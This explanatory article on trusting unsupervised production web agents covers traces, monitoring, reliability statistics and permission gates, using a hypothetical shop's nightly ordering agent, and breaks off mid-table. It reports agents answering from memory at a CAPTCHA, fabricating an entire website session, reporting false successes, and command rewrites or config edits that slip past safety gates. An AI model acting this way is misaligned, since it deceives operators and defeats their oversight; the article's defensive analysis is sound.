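# Observability, monitoring and error handling as grounds for trusting production web agents

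## What a production web agent is and what its operator cannot see

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading web pages and clicking, typing and submitting forms on them. Someone describes the task in ordinary language, and a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses the steps. Businesses and private users use web agents for tasks such as comparing prices, collecting documents from portals and placing orders. A production web agent works on live websites, with real accounts and real money, for someone who is not watching. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that delegates the tasks and answers for the results.

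An operator who does not watch a run has to judge it from the records it leaves: a report, some stored data, perhaps an alert. Whether those records are enough to justify leaving the agent unsupervised depends on what they contain, who checks them, and how the agent behaves when a website breaks, changes or blocks it.

A hypothetical small hardware shop buys its screws, paint and sandpaper from one wholesaler, whose website for trade customers is the only way software can access its systems. At 2 a.m. every night, the shop's agent signs in, looks up the items that have run low, puts them in the basket, submits the order and writes a short report. The owner reads it at 8 a.m.

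### The loop, and how it differs from a script

At each step the agent takes in the current page, the model picks a next move, and software carries it out in the browser. The cycle then repeats with the resulting page. Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing*, find this cycle in most web agents today. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes it as ending when the task is complete, the agent cannot make progress or the agent decides to stop. The shop's order might take thirty steps: sign in, find the search box, type the name of a screw, read the result, set a quantity, and so on until the agent submits the order.

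Some agents receive a screenshot of a page and return the coordinates of a click. Others receive text, often the accessibility tree, a condensed description of the page that browsers keep for screen readers. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), a report on a year of running such an agent in production, gives the example of a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that fills over 100 lines of the page's code but only a few lines of the tree. The tree has gaps, though, because site developers leave many buttons without labels. In Vardanyan's design, the model receives only the newest page and the notes it wrote about earlier ones, for instance that a form went through and an order number appeared. If a note is wrong, later steps build on the error.

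The model in a web agent reads and acts on pages through ordinary software called the harness. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a competition on live websites, and divides each step into parsing the model's reply, executing the action, reporting its effect and showing the model the next view. A fault at any of these points can look like bad reasoning. In an early version, every click landed at three quarters of its intended coordinates because the interface to the model had shrunk the screenshots. A version that used the same model but corrected this and some other things completed 20 of 24 development tasks, up from 8.

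Long before language models, companies automated websites with fixed scripts. A programmer writes every step in advance and identifies each target by its selector, an address in the page's code such as "#submit-btn". If the site's owner redesigns the page, the selector may no longer match anything, and the script stops. An agent instead gets a description of its target. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to click the main button in the checkout form. The agent looks for something that fits the description, so it can keep working after a redesign that would stop a script, but it may also click the wrong button and continue.

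Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, compared a script with an agent on a medical laboratory's portal. Both had to fetch the mammography and breast ultrasound reports of 69 patients and repeat the task a week later.

| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on which reports to collect | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
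| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |
| Reports missed, first round | 0 | 5 |
| Reports missed, second round | 0 | 0 |

The script also made mistakes. The researchers found in its logs that it had sometimes picked the wrong frame of the page, or one that was still loading, and they fixed it. They found no cause for the agent's five missed reports and left the question to future work. These unexplained misses may matter more to an operator than the two percentage points. The paper also reports that the agent completed downloads for 100% of registered patients, which is consistent with five missed reports only if a report fetched in either round counted. The portal's layout stayed the same throughout, so the study does not test adaptability, the reason one would choose an agent over a script.

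### Why a web page is a hard surface to work on

The wholesaler could have offered an application programming interface (API), a documented set of commands that lets software send a product number and a quantity and get a structured answer. On a web page, the agent has only clicks and keystrokes, and the effect of a click depends on context. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists some of the factors: which field has keyboard focus, timing, window layout, passing notifications, and application state that the screen does not show.

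Han's logs contain several such cases. One common kind of drop-down menu opens in a window that the browser draws outside the page, so the menu never appears in the screenshot. In one task the model clicked it nine times and gave up. In another case, a click inside an embedded frame worked, but the harness reported no detectable change, so the model abandoned the action. In 15 of 305 local runs, the model appended stray formatting markers to its replies, and the harness typed them into search boxes. One site included the markers in its search and returned nothing. On the wholesaler's site, an empty result like that would look the same as an item being out of stock.

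How a site's owner builds its pages strongly affects whether an agent completes its task. Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026), in *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, built two versions of a prototype shop, an ordinary one and one with explicit labels and machine-readable product data. Across 300 runs with three models, agents fully met the task in 49.3% of runs on the ordinary version and 89.3% on the other. The second version also carried some extra information, so the whole gain cannot be credited to clearer labels, and the models are now old. The runs that annotators marked as partly right are more telling for an operator. There were 43 on the ordinary shop and 3 on the other, and in many of them the agent had found the right page or product but left something out.

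Agents that work through screens do worse than other agents in some comparisons, but newer results are more mixed. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), agents with structured interfaces scored on average 9 points higher than agents that browsed pages on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong and missing answers. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) set both kinds of agent the same 440 desktop tasks. The best agent working through the screen completed 59.1%, and the best one working through typed commands completed 48.2%. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) found the two within four points of each other, but it tested navigation and image-marking tasks, not websites.

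Success rates for typed commands and for clicking through pages may converge, but clicking remains harder to check afterwards. A typed command leaves one line with its inputs and result, while a session of clicks leaves a long trail that someone has to interpret using the pages as they stood at the time. Jiang and colleagues, who propose that websites publish typed actions for agents, describe a request to rank hotels by their total distance to a set of museums. A browser agent produced a ranking without ever computing and adding up the distances, and a reader could not have known that without going through the agent's steps.

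An API does not remove the problem either. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), an agent sent a command to switch to another user's account and received HTTP 200, the standard code for success, but the switch never took effect. A browser agent made the switch in two clicks. Jiang and colleagues note that public APIs also tend to cover searches and lookups but leave out the steps that finish a task, such as cancelling a subscription from inside a signed-in session. The shop has a web agent because it faces this gap.

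### Who is involved

The shop is the operator. The agent vendor built the agent or rents it out, and may hold the detailed records. The wholesaler owns the site, and its database is the authoritative record of what the shop has ordered. The agent's errors can also affect people who never agreed to its use, such as a builder whose paint does not arrive, or another shop that finds the warehouse empty because the agent ordered ten times too much.

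Courts have begun to distinguish these roles. On 4 August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI browser acts on Amazon's website for its users. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the court held that on these facts the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the site under the federal anti-hacking statute. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that the case continues and that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

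According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), regulators want responsibility for damage to lie with whoever deploys the agent, not with the vendor of the model. The shop could then have to answer for an order whose records are held by the vendor and the wholesaler. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility more finely. The agent's provider would answer for actions outside the task and for missing logs, the website for refusing an agent without a logged reason, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding warnings. Third parties are in a worse position than the shop. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found effects on them clearly visible in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but the people affected were rarely notified or given a way to challenge the agent's action.

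### Actions that outlast the night

The shop's agent mostly reads information as it searches, opens product pages and compares prices. A misreading does little harm until a later step relies on it. A state-changing action alters back-end state, which is the data in the website's own database, regardless of what the page displays. Filling the basket makes a small change to that data, and submitting the order makes one that also spends money.

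Some of these changes are reversible. The agent can empty a basket, and the shop may be able to cancel an order until the warehouse packs it, but nobody takes back paint mixed to a special colour. Reversibility therefore depends on the site owner's rules and on timing. If the warehouse packs at six and the agent's owner reads the report at eight, an order that was reversible at two is final before anyone looks at it. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* fear this combination of a failing agent with "write access" and harm that nobody can roll back. Vardanyan proposes putting limits in code. The software around the model can block a click on any element whose label includes "refund" or "delete" unless explicit confirmation is present. This works for labelled elements, but the software has much less information to check when the agent clicks by bare coordinates.

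### What can go wrong, and the words for dealing with it

Most of the shop's problems will be mundane. For example, a page may load slowly, so the agent reads only half of a product list and concludes that the missing items are out of stock. Vardanyan describes another case, in which the agent knows a "Cancel" button as element 10, but the page redraws and a "Delete" button can take the same number. His system labels each reference with the version of the page it came from and blocks the click if the page has since changed.

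An agent may submit an order and lose the connection before the confirmation arrives. The screen looks the same whether or not the order went through. Submitting it again could cause a double delivery, but if the first attempt failed, doing nothing could leave the shelves empty.

Sites have several ways to keep agents out, including CAPTCHAs, which are tests meant to tell people from programs. When an early version of Han's agent met one, it answered the task question from memory instead of from the site. In another of Han's runs, the model wrote an entire fictitious session in a single reply, including invented responses from the website, and submitted an answer at the first step. Anyone who took that text for a record would think the session had taken place.

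Observability is how far someone can reconstruct a system's behaviour from the data it emits, chiefly from the trace, the ordered record of one run. Monitoring is checking that data, during or after the run, for signs that something went wrong. The shop could have observability without monitoring if it kept a complete record that nobody opened. Error handling is what the agent does when a step fails or its result is uncertain. It can wait, retry, take another route, stop, or escalate, which means handing the decision to a person.

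An agent fails gracefully when it stops within the task's limits, leaves a known state and accurately reports what it did not do. For example, it might report "Nothing ordered, basket empty, CAPTCHA at sign-in", and the owner can then order by phone. A false success is worse, because the agent reports the run as complete although the required change never happened. To prevent this, *Tactile* (2026), a design for agents that operate computers, requires the agent to look again after every action that changes the state, and to record when the evidence for success is weak.

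### The argument from the observation gap

TinyFish, a company that runs web agents across thousands of sites, calls the operator's problem the "observation gap". It argues that people come to trust a spreadsheet by making each move themselves and seeing the result. An agent that tracks competitors' prices, however, makes hundreds of small choices while the customer is in meetings, such as whether to retry, whether an odd price is real, and whether a CAPTCHA is worth escalating. The customer can then judge only the aggregate outcomes. TinyFish calls this delegation rather than cooperation, and advises organisations to decide in advance when the agent's judgment is enough and when a person must step in.

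TinyFish has an interest in the conclusion because it sells this kind of infrastructure, at $0.016 per agent step. In *The Web Outgrew the Browser*, the company advertises a "full audit trail" to businesses and supports its argument by describing its own operations rather than citing failure rates.

The argument seems to describe the operator's position correctly, whoever makes it. The contrast with spreadsheets could be sharper. Nobody watches a spreadsheet calculate, but anyone can run it again on the same figures and get the same answer. Schulz and colleagues' agent did not give the same answers when it was run on the same patients a week apart.

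Judging by aggregate outcomes is the weaker part, because an aggregate counts a false success as a success. TinyFish writes that customers learn of the agent's decisions through the output, which either arrives with appropriate confidence flags or doesn't, but those flags come from the system being judged. Averages also suit some tasks better than others. One wrong price among two thousand hardly matters to a pricing team, but 400 tins of paint instead of 40 are a problem for the shop even if the previous 300 nights went well.

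For actions that change state, the operator needs evidence about the individual run, and some of it has to come from outside the agent. The shop's owner can check the agent's report against the wholesaler's list of orders in a minute. An operator with agents on two thousand sites cannot do that by hand and has to rely on the records and whatever software checks them.

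## What an operator would need to be shown

To leave the agent alone at 2 a.m., the shop's owner needs evidence on five points. The record has to be complete enough for someone who was not there to reconstruct what the agent ordered and which versions of the model and website were in use. When a run fails, a person or a monitor has to detect it. The agent's report has to match the wholesaler's list of orders. The agent has to stop when it reaches a spending cap, encounters a CAPTCHA or cannot resolve an uncertainty. And the failure has to be discovered while someone can still undo it, which for the shop means before the warehouse packs at six.

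The owner can test all of this. She can ask someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct last Tuesday's order from the record. She can put a wrong quantity in the basket and see whether an alert arrives, and how soon. She can also compare a month of reports with the wholesaler's list, and give the agent a task in which the only right response is to stop.

The owner has to decide what counts as a failure before such tests can produce a failure rate. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. They count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the matter to a person. By that rule, a night that ends with "Nothing ordered, CAPTCHA at sign-in" is a success, even though the shelves stay empty. The shop will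 probably want to count such nights too, but separately from nights when the agent ordered the wrong thing.

### Dimensions of reliability

Most tests of agents report one number, the share of tasks completed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with twelve metrics in four dimensions, taken from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering. The paper applies them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 165 GAIA research questions that require web browsing and work with files, and 26 τ-bench tasks that simulate an airline customer service desk. Pan and colleagues later added recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. They presented these as questions to measure and reported no test results of their own.

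| Dimension | What it measures | Findings on the 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of one task have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same | Low consistency of outcomes in all models; similar actions, but in varying order |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Little loss from faults and formats in most models; large differences on rewording |
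| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures | Better match in recent models; separation no better on GAIA, and sometimes worse |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds the most common |
| Recoverability | Whether someone can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure, and how long this takes | No results |
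| Governability | Whether people can audit the agent's decisions and constrain it over time | No results |

The consistency score for outcomes shows how these metrics differ from accuracy. The researchers ran each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, the task scores (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds three times out of five gets 0.04, while one that always succeeds or always fails gets 1. Consistent failure is something the shop owner can plan around. If the agent never manages to order mixed paint, the owner orders it by phone, but if it manages on three nights out of five, the owner has to check every night.

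Predictability has three metrics, all based on the agent's rating of its own confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration compares these ratings with the results. For example, tasks rated at 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. The Brier score, based on the squared gap between confidence and outcome, combines the two. An agent that reports 97% confidence on every order and gets 97% of them right has perfect calibration, but the owner still does not know which orders to check. Rabanser and colleagues found this weakness on GAIA, and it counts against relying on an agent's own confidence flags.

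Overall reliability rose only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose more. The researchers accept that the distinction between reliability and accuracy would disappear for a model that never fails, because it would also be perfectly consistent, but they say current models are far from perfect accuracy.

They keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide catastrophic harm that an agent does only 1% of the time. Their safety figures come from an LLM judge, a language model that assessed violations from the record, so they include its mistakes. The good robustness results also deserve caution because the tests altered details such as field names and date formats but not document layouts, and the shop should worry about a redesigned order page.

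### What a clean record proves

If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%, since any higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is close to 3/*n* when *p* is small, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*. Three hundred runs without a failure therefore support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact number as 299 and credits the underlying result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised it in 1983.

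This assumes that someone notices every failure. If monitors catch only a share *r* of failures (their recall), a run produces a detected failure with probability *p* × *r*. The same derivation bounds *p* × *r* by 3/*n*, and therefore *p* by 3/(*n r*). With *r* = 0.5, three hundred runs without an alert support only the claim that the failure rate is below 2%.

| Runs without a visible failure | Time at one run a night | Upper bound, all failures noticed | Upper bound, half noticed |
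|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 26% | 52% |
| 59 | 2 months | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3 months | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 10 months | 1% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 82 years | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The correction works only if the operator knows *r*, and *r* depends on the kind of failure. If a monitor catches every crashed browser but no false successes, *r* is zero for false successes, and no number of nights without a detected failure can bound their rate. A failure that the owner discovers at eight belongs in the statistics, but by then the paint is already on the van. To estimate the harm, the shop also needs a smaller figure, the share of failures that it catches and reverses before six.

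The first row of the table corresponds to a rule in actual use, which lets an agent act alone after ten approvals without a rejection. Taneja and Weber (2026) criticise this rule in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*. The 26% is the highest failure rate that ten clean runs cannot rule out. Taneja and Weber also warn against reading it as the chance that the eleventh run fails, which is probably much lower (about 8% if every failure rate was equally plausible at the start).

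An agent can also have a clean record by chance. If it places an order every night and fails 1% of the time, it has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 nights without a failure, but a 97% chance of failing at least once in a year. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) draws this distinction for tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, where a clean result is evidence about single attempts but the risk in deployment comes from many.

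Some developers therefore demand that repeated runs all succeed. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) uses a metric called pass^k, under which a test case passes only if all *k* runs succeed, and requires every case to pass where safety or authority is at stake. How strict this is depends on *k*, since five successful runs of a case are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% on that case. A vendor's claim of "0% failures" may be even weaker evidence. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which audits what AI developers publish, points out that a zero reported without a denominator or a rounding convention may not mean that no failure occurred.

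### When the runs are not independent

The wholesaler's site will change during those ten months. If it introduced a new checkout twenty nights ago, the shop has only twenty clean runs on the current checkout, and the bound for those runs is 14%. The other 280 nights are still evidence that the agent can sign in and search, provided those pages stayed the same. An update to the model can invalidate that evidence too, perhaps without the shop knowing about the update. Pan and colleagues write that evidence expires when the model, its sources or its tools change, and they call for retesting whatever the change affects.

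An operator with agents on two thousand sites collects 300 runs within minutes, but those runs all use the same model and harness on the same night. A harness fault like the misplaced clicks in Han's early version could affect all of them at once. In the extreme case, where a single common cause determines whether all the runs succeed or fail, 300 clean runs count as one observation, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 95%.

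Clustering can also create a false appearance of progress. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 on which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month. But its monthly counts varied twice as much as independent events would have, and once the researchers allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish the decline from zero. The researchers knew the mileage, but records of agent failures often lack a comparable measure of exposure, and without one an operator cannot compute a rate.

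Adding a second agent to check the first raises the same difficulty. If the first agent gets 1% of orders wrong and the checker misses 10% of errors, multiplying the two gives an undetected error rate of 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the checker's misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. For example, if both agents read the same half-loaded product list, both may conclude that the wholesaler has run out of sandpaper.

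In classical engineering, a reliability figure applies to a fixed mix of demands under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents do not yet meet these conditions, because an agent may face any page and any instruction. The shop's agent comes closer than a general assistant would, because it does one task on one site and the shop has a fairly clear idea of what counts as failure. The shop could honestly report a failure rate for ordinary orders on the current version of the site, as long as it restarts the count when something important changes.

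### Rare and severe harm

The owner could tolerate a wrong box of screws a few times a year, but an order for 400 tins of paint instead of 40 might wipe out a month's profit. Suppose the owner would accept such an order once in ten thousand nights. To support that rate from experience alone, the shop would need 30,000 nights without one, or 82 years. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one in a billion flight hours. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that demonstrating a failure rate that low by sampling would take about three billion runs without a failure.

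Success at ordinary tasks is poor evidence that an agent avoids rare harms. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts that finds no harm. This result is informative about common harms, but it does little to help someone decide whether a harm occurs once in 1,000 cases or once in 2,000. The odds in favour of the higher rate fall by less than a quarter.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* proposes proving most cases safe by reasoning about the program, so that sampling has to cover only the rest. Nobody can do that for a large language model choosing clicks, but it is much more feasible for a few lines of code that count the tins in a basket and block any order over fifty.

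### Trust from a track record

People already delegate more to those who get good results. A new employee places small orders under supervision and later gets the company card. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the idea to agents. Those with a low reputation work under transaction caps and mandatory oversight, while those with a high reputation work with minimal intervention, which saves the effort of monitoring them. Reputation would be a set of signed credentials for particular kinds of work, so a good record in translating contracts would not entitle an agent to buy paint.

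The case for judging an agent by its results is better than the arithmetic might suggest. The owner cares about results, and a permission system can only confirm that the agent was allowed to buy forty tins of white paint. Someone has to check the shelves to find out whether white was the colour that had run out. Clean records are also strong evidence about fairly common failures. In Kaur's calculation, when the question is whether a harm occurs in 1% or 0.5% of cases, a clean result on 520 tests carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm.

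Approving everything by hand is not a stable alternative either. Taneja and Weber expect operators to switch off a control that interrupts them at every consequential step. Operators therefore need a rule for when to stop requiring approval, and Taneja and Weber derive theirs from the failure rate the operator will tolerate. A tolerance of 5% requires 59 clean approvals in a row, and 2% requires 149. A rejection resets the count to zero, so an agent that actually failed 5% of the time would need 392 approvals on average to reach 59 in a row.

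Under this rule, the shop's agent might fill the basket for the owner to approve, then submit orders alone after 59 clean nights. At a 5% failure rate, the shop could still expect up to 18 bad orders a year, so a careful owner would wait longer. A more serious problem is that the owner was reviewing the orders during those 59 nights. Taneja and Weber concede that if the reviewer was catching the bad cases, the record is evidence about the reviewer. They know of no way to solve this problem using the approvals alone.

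*Minimal Oversight* (2026) at least separates the success rate of the agent's uncorrected work from the rate after human correction. The shop can do the same if it stores every basket as the agent proposed it and counts each correction as a failure. This would give the shop a usable estimate of how the agent performs on ordinary nights, though only for mistakes the owner can spot. The shop would learn very little about the first night after a redesign, or about the order for 400 tins.

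### Trust from enforced limits

The rival view is that an agent should not have the power to do serious damage, however good its record. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, whose company Coralogix builds guardrails for agents, says that a prompt can describe a boundary but cannot enforce it. He says a business has to assume that an agent able to cross the boundary might at some point do so. His company places a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. The checkpoint automatically allows approved kinds of reading, applies tighter checks to reversible changes, and requires a person to approve irreversible ones.

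Such a limit is useful because it does not depend on a failure rate. A cap of fifty tins works equally well on the first night and the three-hundredth, after a model update, and when a thousand agents fail at once. Good average performance does not loosen it either. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, argues that good performance elsewhere should never offset a failed mandatory check. In his example, an agent preparing a medication order has to stop if the patient's medication list is out of date, however well the agent usually performs.

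Zabolotnii compared such mandatory checks with a scoring rule that adds up weighted risk signals and blocks an action above a threshold. The test used constructed cases in which a coding agent wanted to write to a file. With weights and a threshold from a published example, the scoring rule allowed 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. After he tuned it in hindsight, it matched the mandatory checks in every case, because any single signal was now enough to block an action. A model from another vendor then wrote new cases without seeing the checks. Both the checks and the scoring rule let through 35 of 79 planted faults because neither had a detector for them, so enforcement can still miss faults that nobody thought to check for.

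The checkpoint also has to be sound. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) recalls the traditional computer security requirements that nobody can bypass or tamper with the mechanism, and that it is small or structured enough for people to evaluate. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems for agents, found many that enforce their rules deterministically but none with a proof that the enforcement is correct. Taneja and Weber, who work for the company behind one such gate, acknowledge that an agent with access to the machine could edit the configuration that installs it. When they rewrote dangerous commands in equivalent forms, the gate recognised 52% on average across eight techniques, and none of the rewrites that spread the action over several commands.

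A cap on the 2 a.m. order would block the 400 tins, as the owner wants. The best place to set it is the shop's account with the wholesaler, if the wholesaler offers such a setting, because the agent cannot change it there. The next best option is software that checks the basket before submission, although this depends on the page showing the true contents. If the agent orders twice after a lost connection, two orders of forty tins would each pass a limit of fifty, just as the gate in Taneja and Weber's test missed actions split into several parts. The limit therefore has to apply to the night's total. If a person had to approve every irreversible step, the basket would wait until eight and miss the six o'clock packing.

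Limits do not stop the agent from ordering forty tins of the wrong colour. Nor do they help on a night when it orders nothing and reports success, because there is no action to block. Such errors are likely to be much more frequent than the spectacular ones, and only monitoring or a check against the wholesaler's list will find them. Monitoring therefore seems to be more than a supplement, because the monitored record shows how often the shop loses money, while the cap only limits the loss on a single night.

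The two views overlap, since *Intelligent AI Delegation* also starts agents off under caps. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes a workable middle position, in which the agent acts alone within agreed limits, asks at the boundary, and escalates or abstains beyond it. The standard for acting alone is never lower for a more serious action. The remaining dispute is whether a good enough record should ever remove the cap. Taneja and Weber say no for 13 of their 33 classes of action, including irreversible steps in a user interface. Pan and colleagues would keep irreversible actions gated until the controls have been shown to work in real use.

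The cautious answer looks right for the shop because a record earned under a cap of fifty tins contains only orders of fifty or fewer, however many clean nights it covers. It can justify checking those orders less often, but it contains no evidence about what the agent would do with permission to buy 400.

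## What traces and logs record, and what they leave out

The shop needs a record of each run to count clean nights or to find out why a run went wrong. Engineers usually divide the trace of a run into spans. A span is one timed step, such as a model call or a click, with a start time, a duration and some named fields. All the spans in a run share a trace ID, and each span inside another also stores the ID of the span that contains it, so software can rebuild the run as a tree.

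### One stock order, span by span

Suppose the agent has put 40 tins of white paint in the basket and is about to submit the order. A thorough trace might contain about a hundred spans for signing in, searching and filling the basket, then end with the spans below.

| Start | Span | Main fields | Question they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | Whole run | Task, agent version, requested model | Which agent was at work, and on what? |
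| 02:05:30 | Page snapshot | Screenshot, accessibility tree, page address | What could the model see? |
| 02:05:31 | Model call | Model that answered, prompt, reply, reason for stopping | What did the model choose, and what reason did it give? |
| 02:05:36 | Click | Target element, coordinates, duration, error type | What did the harness press? |
| 02:05:37 | Network response | Address, status code, content | How did the wholesaler's site respond? |
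| 02:05:45 | Final report | Text, order number | What did the agent claim? |

Small differences in these fields can decide whether anyone finds a fault. With Han's misplaced clicks, a trace that stored only the full-size screenshot would show that a click missed its button, but not why. To find the cause, an engineer would need the shrunken image that the model received. Similarly, if the model hit its length limit halfway through a list of low stock, the recorded reason for stopping may be the only sign that the list was incomplete.

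The decision log records the model's choices and its stated reasons for them, but not whether those reasons explain the choices.

### A shared vocabulary that is still changing

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs name and transmit such data. Its conventions for generative AI set common names so that one company's monitoring tool can read traces from another company's agent. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the span for a whole run, and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls and tool calls. The April 2026 versions list no operation for a page snapshot or a click, so a harness that follows them would probably record both as tool calls.

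The conventions require the span that covers a whole run to record the operation and the model's provider. They also require the agent's version and the requested model if these are available, but only recommend recording the model that produced the response. The two models can differ, as in OpenTelemetry's examples, where a program requests "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613". If the harness doesn't record the response model, the shop can't tell from its traces when the model changed, so it won't know from them when to restart its count of clean nights.

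OpenTelemetry advises tracing tools not to capture instructions, inputs, outputs, or the arguments and results of tool calls unless the user switches this on. A default trace of the paint order would therefore show that a tool called "click" ran at 2:05 for half a second without an error, but not which button the agent clicked, what the page displayed or how many tins were in the basket.

OpenTelemetry gives sensible reasons for this default. The content is often large and sensitive, regulations may restrict its storage, and engineers who monitor response times should not necessarily be able to read customers' data. Operators who want the content can attach it to the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for test environments, for example, or keep it in separate storage with its own access controls and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production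 systems with large volumes or sensitive data, although a common way of recording those references was still on its to-do list in April. The shop should ask its vendor which of these options is switched on, because nobody can reconstruct last Tuesday's order without the content.

All these conventions have the status "Development", so they can still change, and they have changed often. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists additions or changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37, for instance, renamed the field for the model's provider. According to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), version 1.42.0 moved the generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could develop at their own pace. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* now only directs readers there. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that the new repository had no official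 release as of 21 August.

Renamed fields can cause failures that go unnoticed. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, compares tools that claim to emit OpenTelemetry data. Groves found that some converted the standard fields into their own and that one sent numbers as text. Another attached tool calls to the parent span instead of giving each its own span, so a click would have no separate start time. He warns that when a dashboard looks for a field under the wrong name, it displays zero and no error message. His ranking of the tools is personal, but operators can easily check for the underlying problem in the raw data.

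For example, the shop could have an alert on failed clicks that reads a field the harness no longer fills, so it would report zero failures every night. OpenTelemetry (2026) notes that an empty dashboard can likewise mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The shop can partly protect itself with a second alert that goes off when no complete trace has arrived by 2:30.

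### Logging from inside the agent

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) proposes a logging package that developers can add to a Python agent without changing the agent's own code. The package wraps each of the agent's public methods, the named operations that other code can call. When the agent calls one, the wrapper writes a start event with a summary of the arguments, runs the method, and then writes either a completion event with the duration and a summary of the result, or an error event. If the agent crashes while the method is running, the start event still shows what it had begun to do, such as submit an order.

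The package sorts events into three groups, which the researchers call surfaces:

- Operational events are the method calls themselves.
- Cognitive events contain the model's prompts and replies, including any reasoning, plans or confidence estimates that the package can extract from them.
- Contextual events are the agent's dealings with websites, databases and files.

Every event has its own ID, a trace ID, a span ID and an exact timestamp, so a reader can link the model's stated plan to the method it called and the resulting request.

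This design has gaps for a web agent. It stores summaries of arguments, which might omit the number of tins. It captures contextual events by modifying common Python libraries for sending web requests. But a web agent's requests to the wholesaler come from the browser, a separate program, so the package would probably miss them unless the harness recorded them itself. AlSayyad and colleagues claim "minimal overhead" but report no experiment or measurement, so their paper offers little evidence beyond showing that someone can build such a log.

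They also decided that a logging failure should never stop the agent. If the connection to the monitoring service fails, the package writes to a local file instead. This makes sense while the agent is searching for screws. When the agent is about to submit an order, however, an operator may prefer that the harness save a log entry first and block the click if it cannot. The shop would then occasionally miss an order because of a full disk, but every order the agent submitted would have a record.

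### Watching the agent from outside

An agent's log records only what passes through the agent's own code. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a single operating system command can bypass it. For example, the log might record a successful "run script" step while the script copies files to a stranger's server. A security tool that monitors the operating system would detect the copying, but not whether it was part of the task.

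AgentSight is designed to combine the two views. It uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. One program reads the agent's exchanges with the model at the point where the computer encrypts and decrypts them. Another records when the agent and its descendant processes start programs, open files or connect to the network. To link a reply from the model to a later event, AgentSight checks whether the event comes from a process that the agent started, whether it follows the reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether it contains a file name, address or command from the reply. A second language model reads the combined trace and judges whether the actions fit the task.

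Zheng and colleagues measured the slowdown with a coding agent, Claude Code, on three tasks, with three runs each way.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
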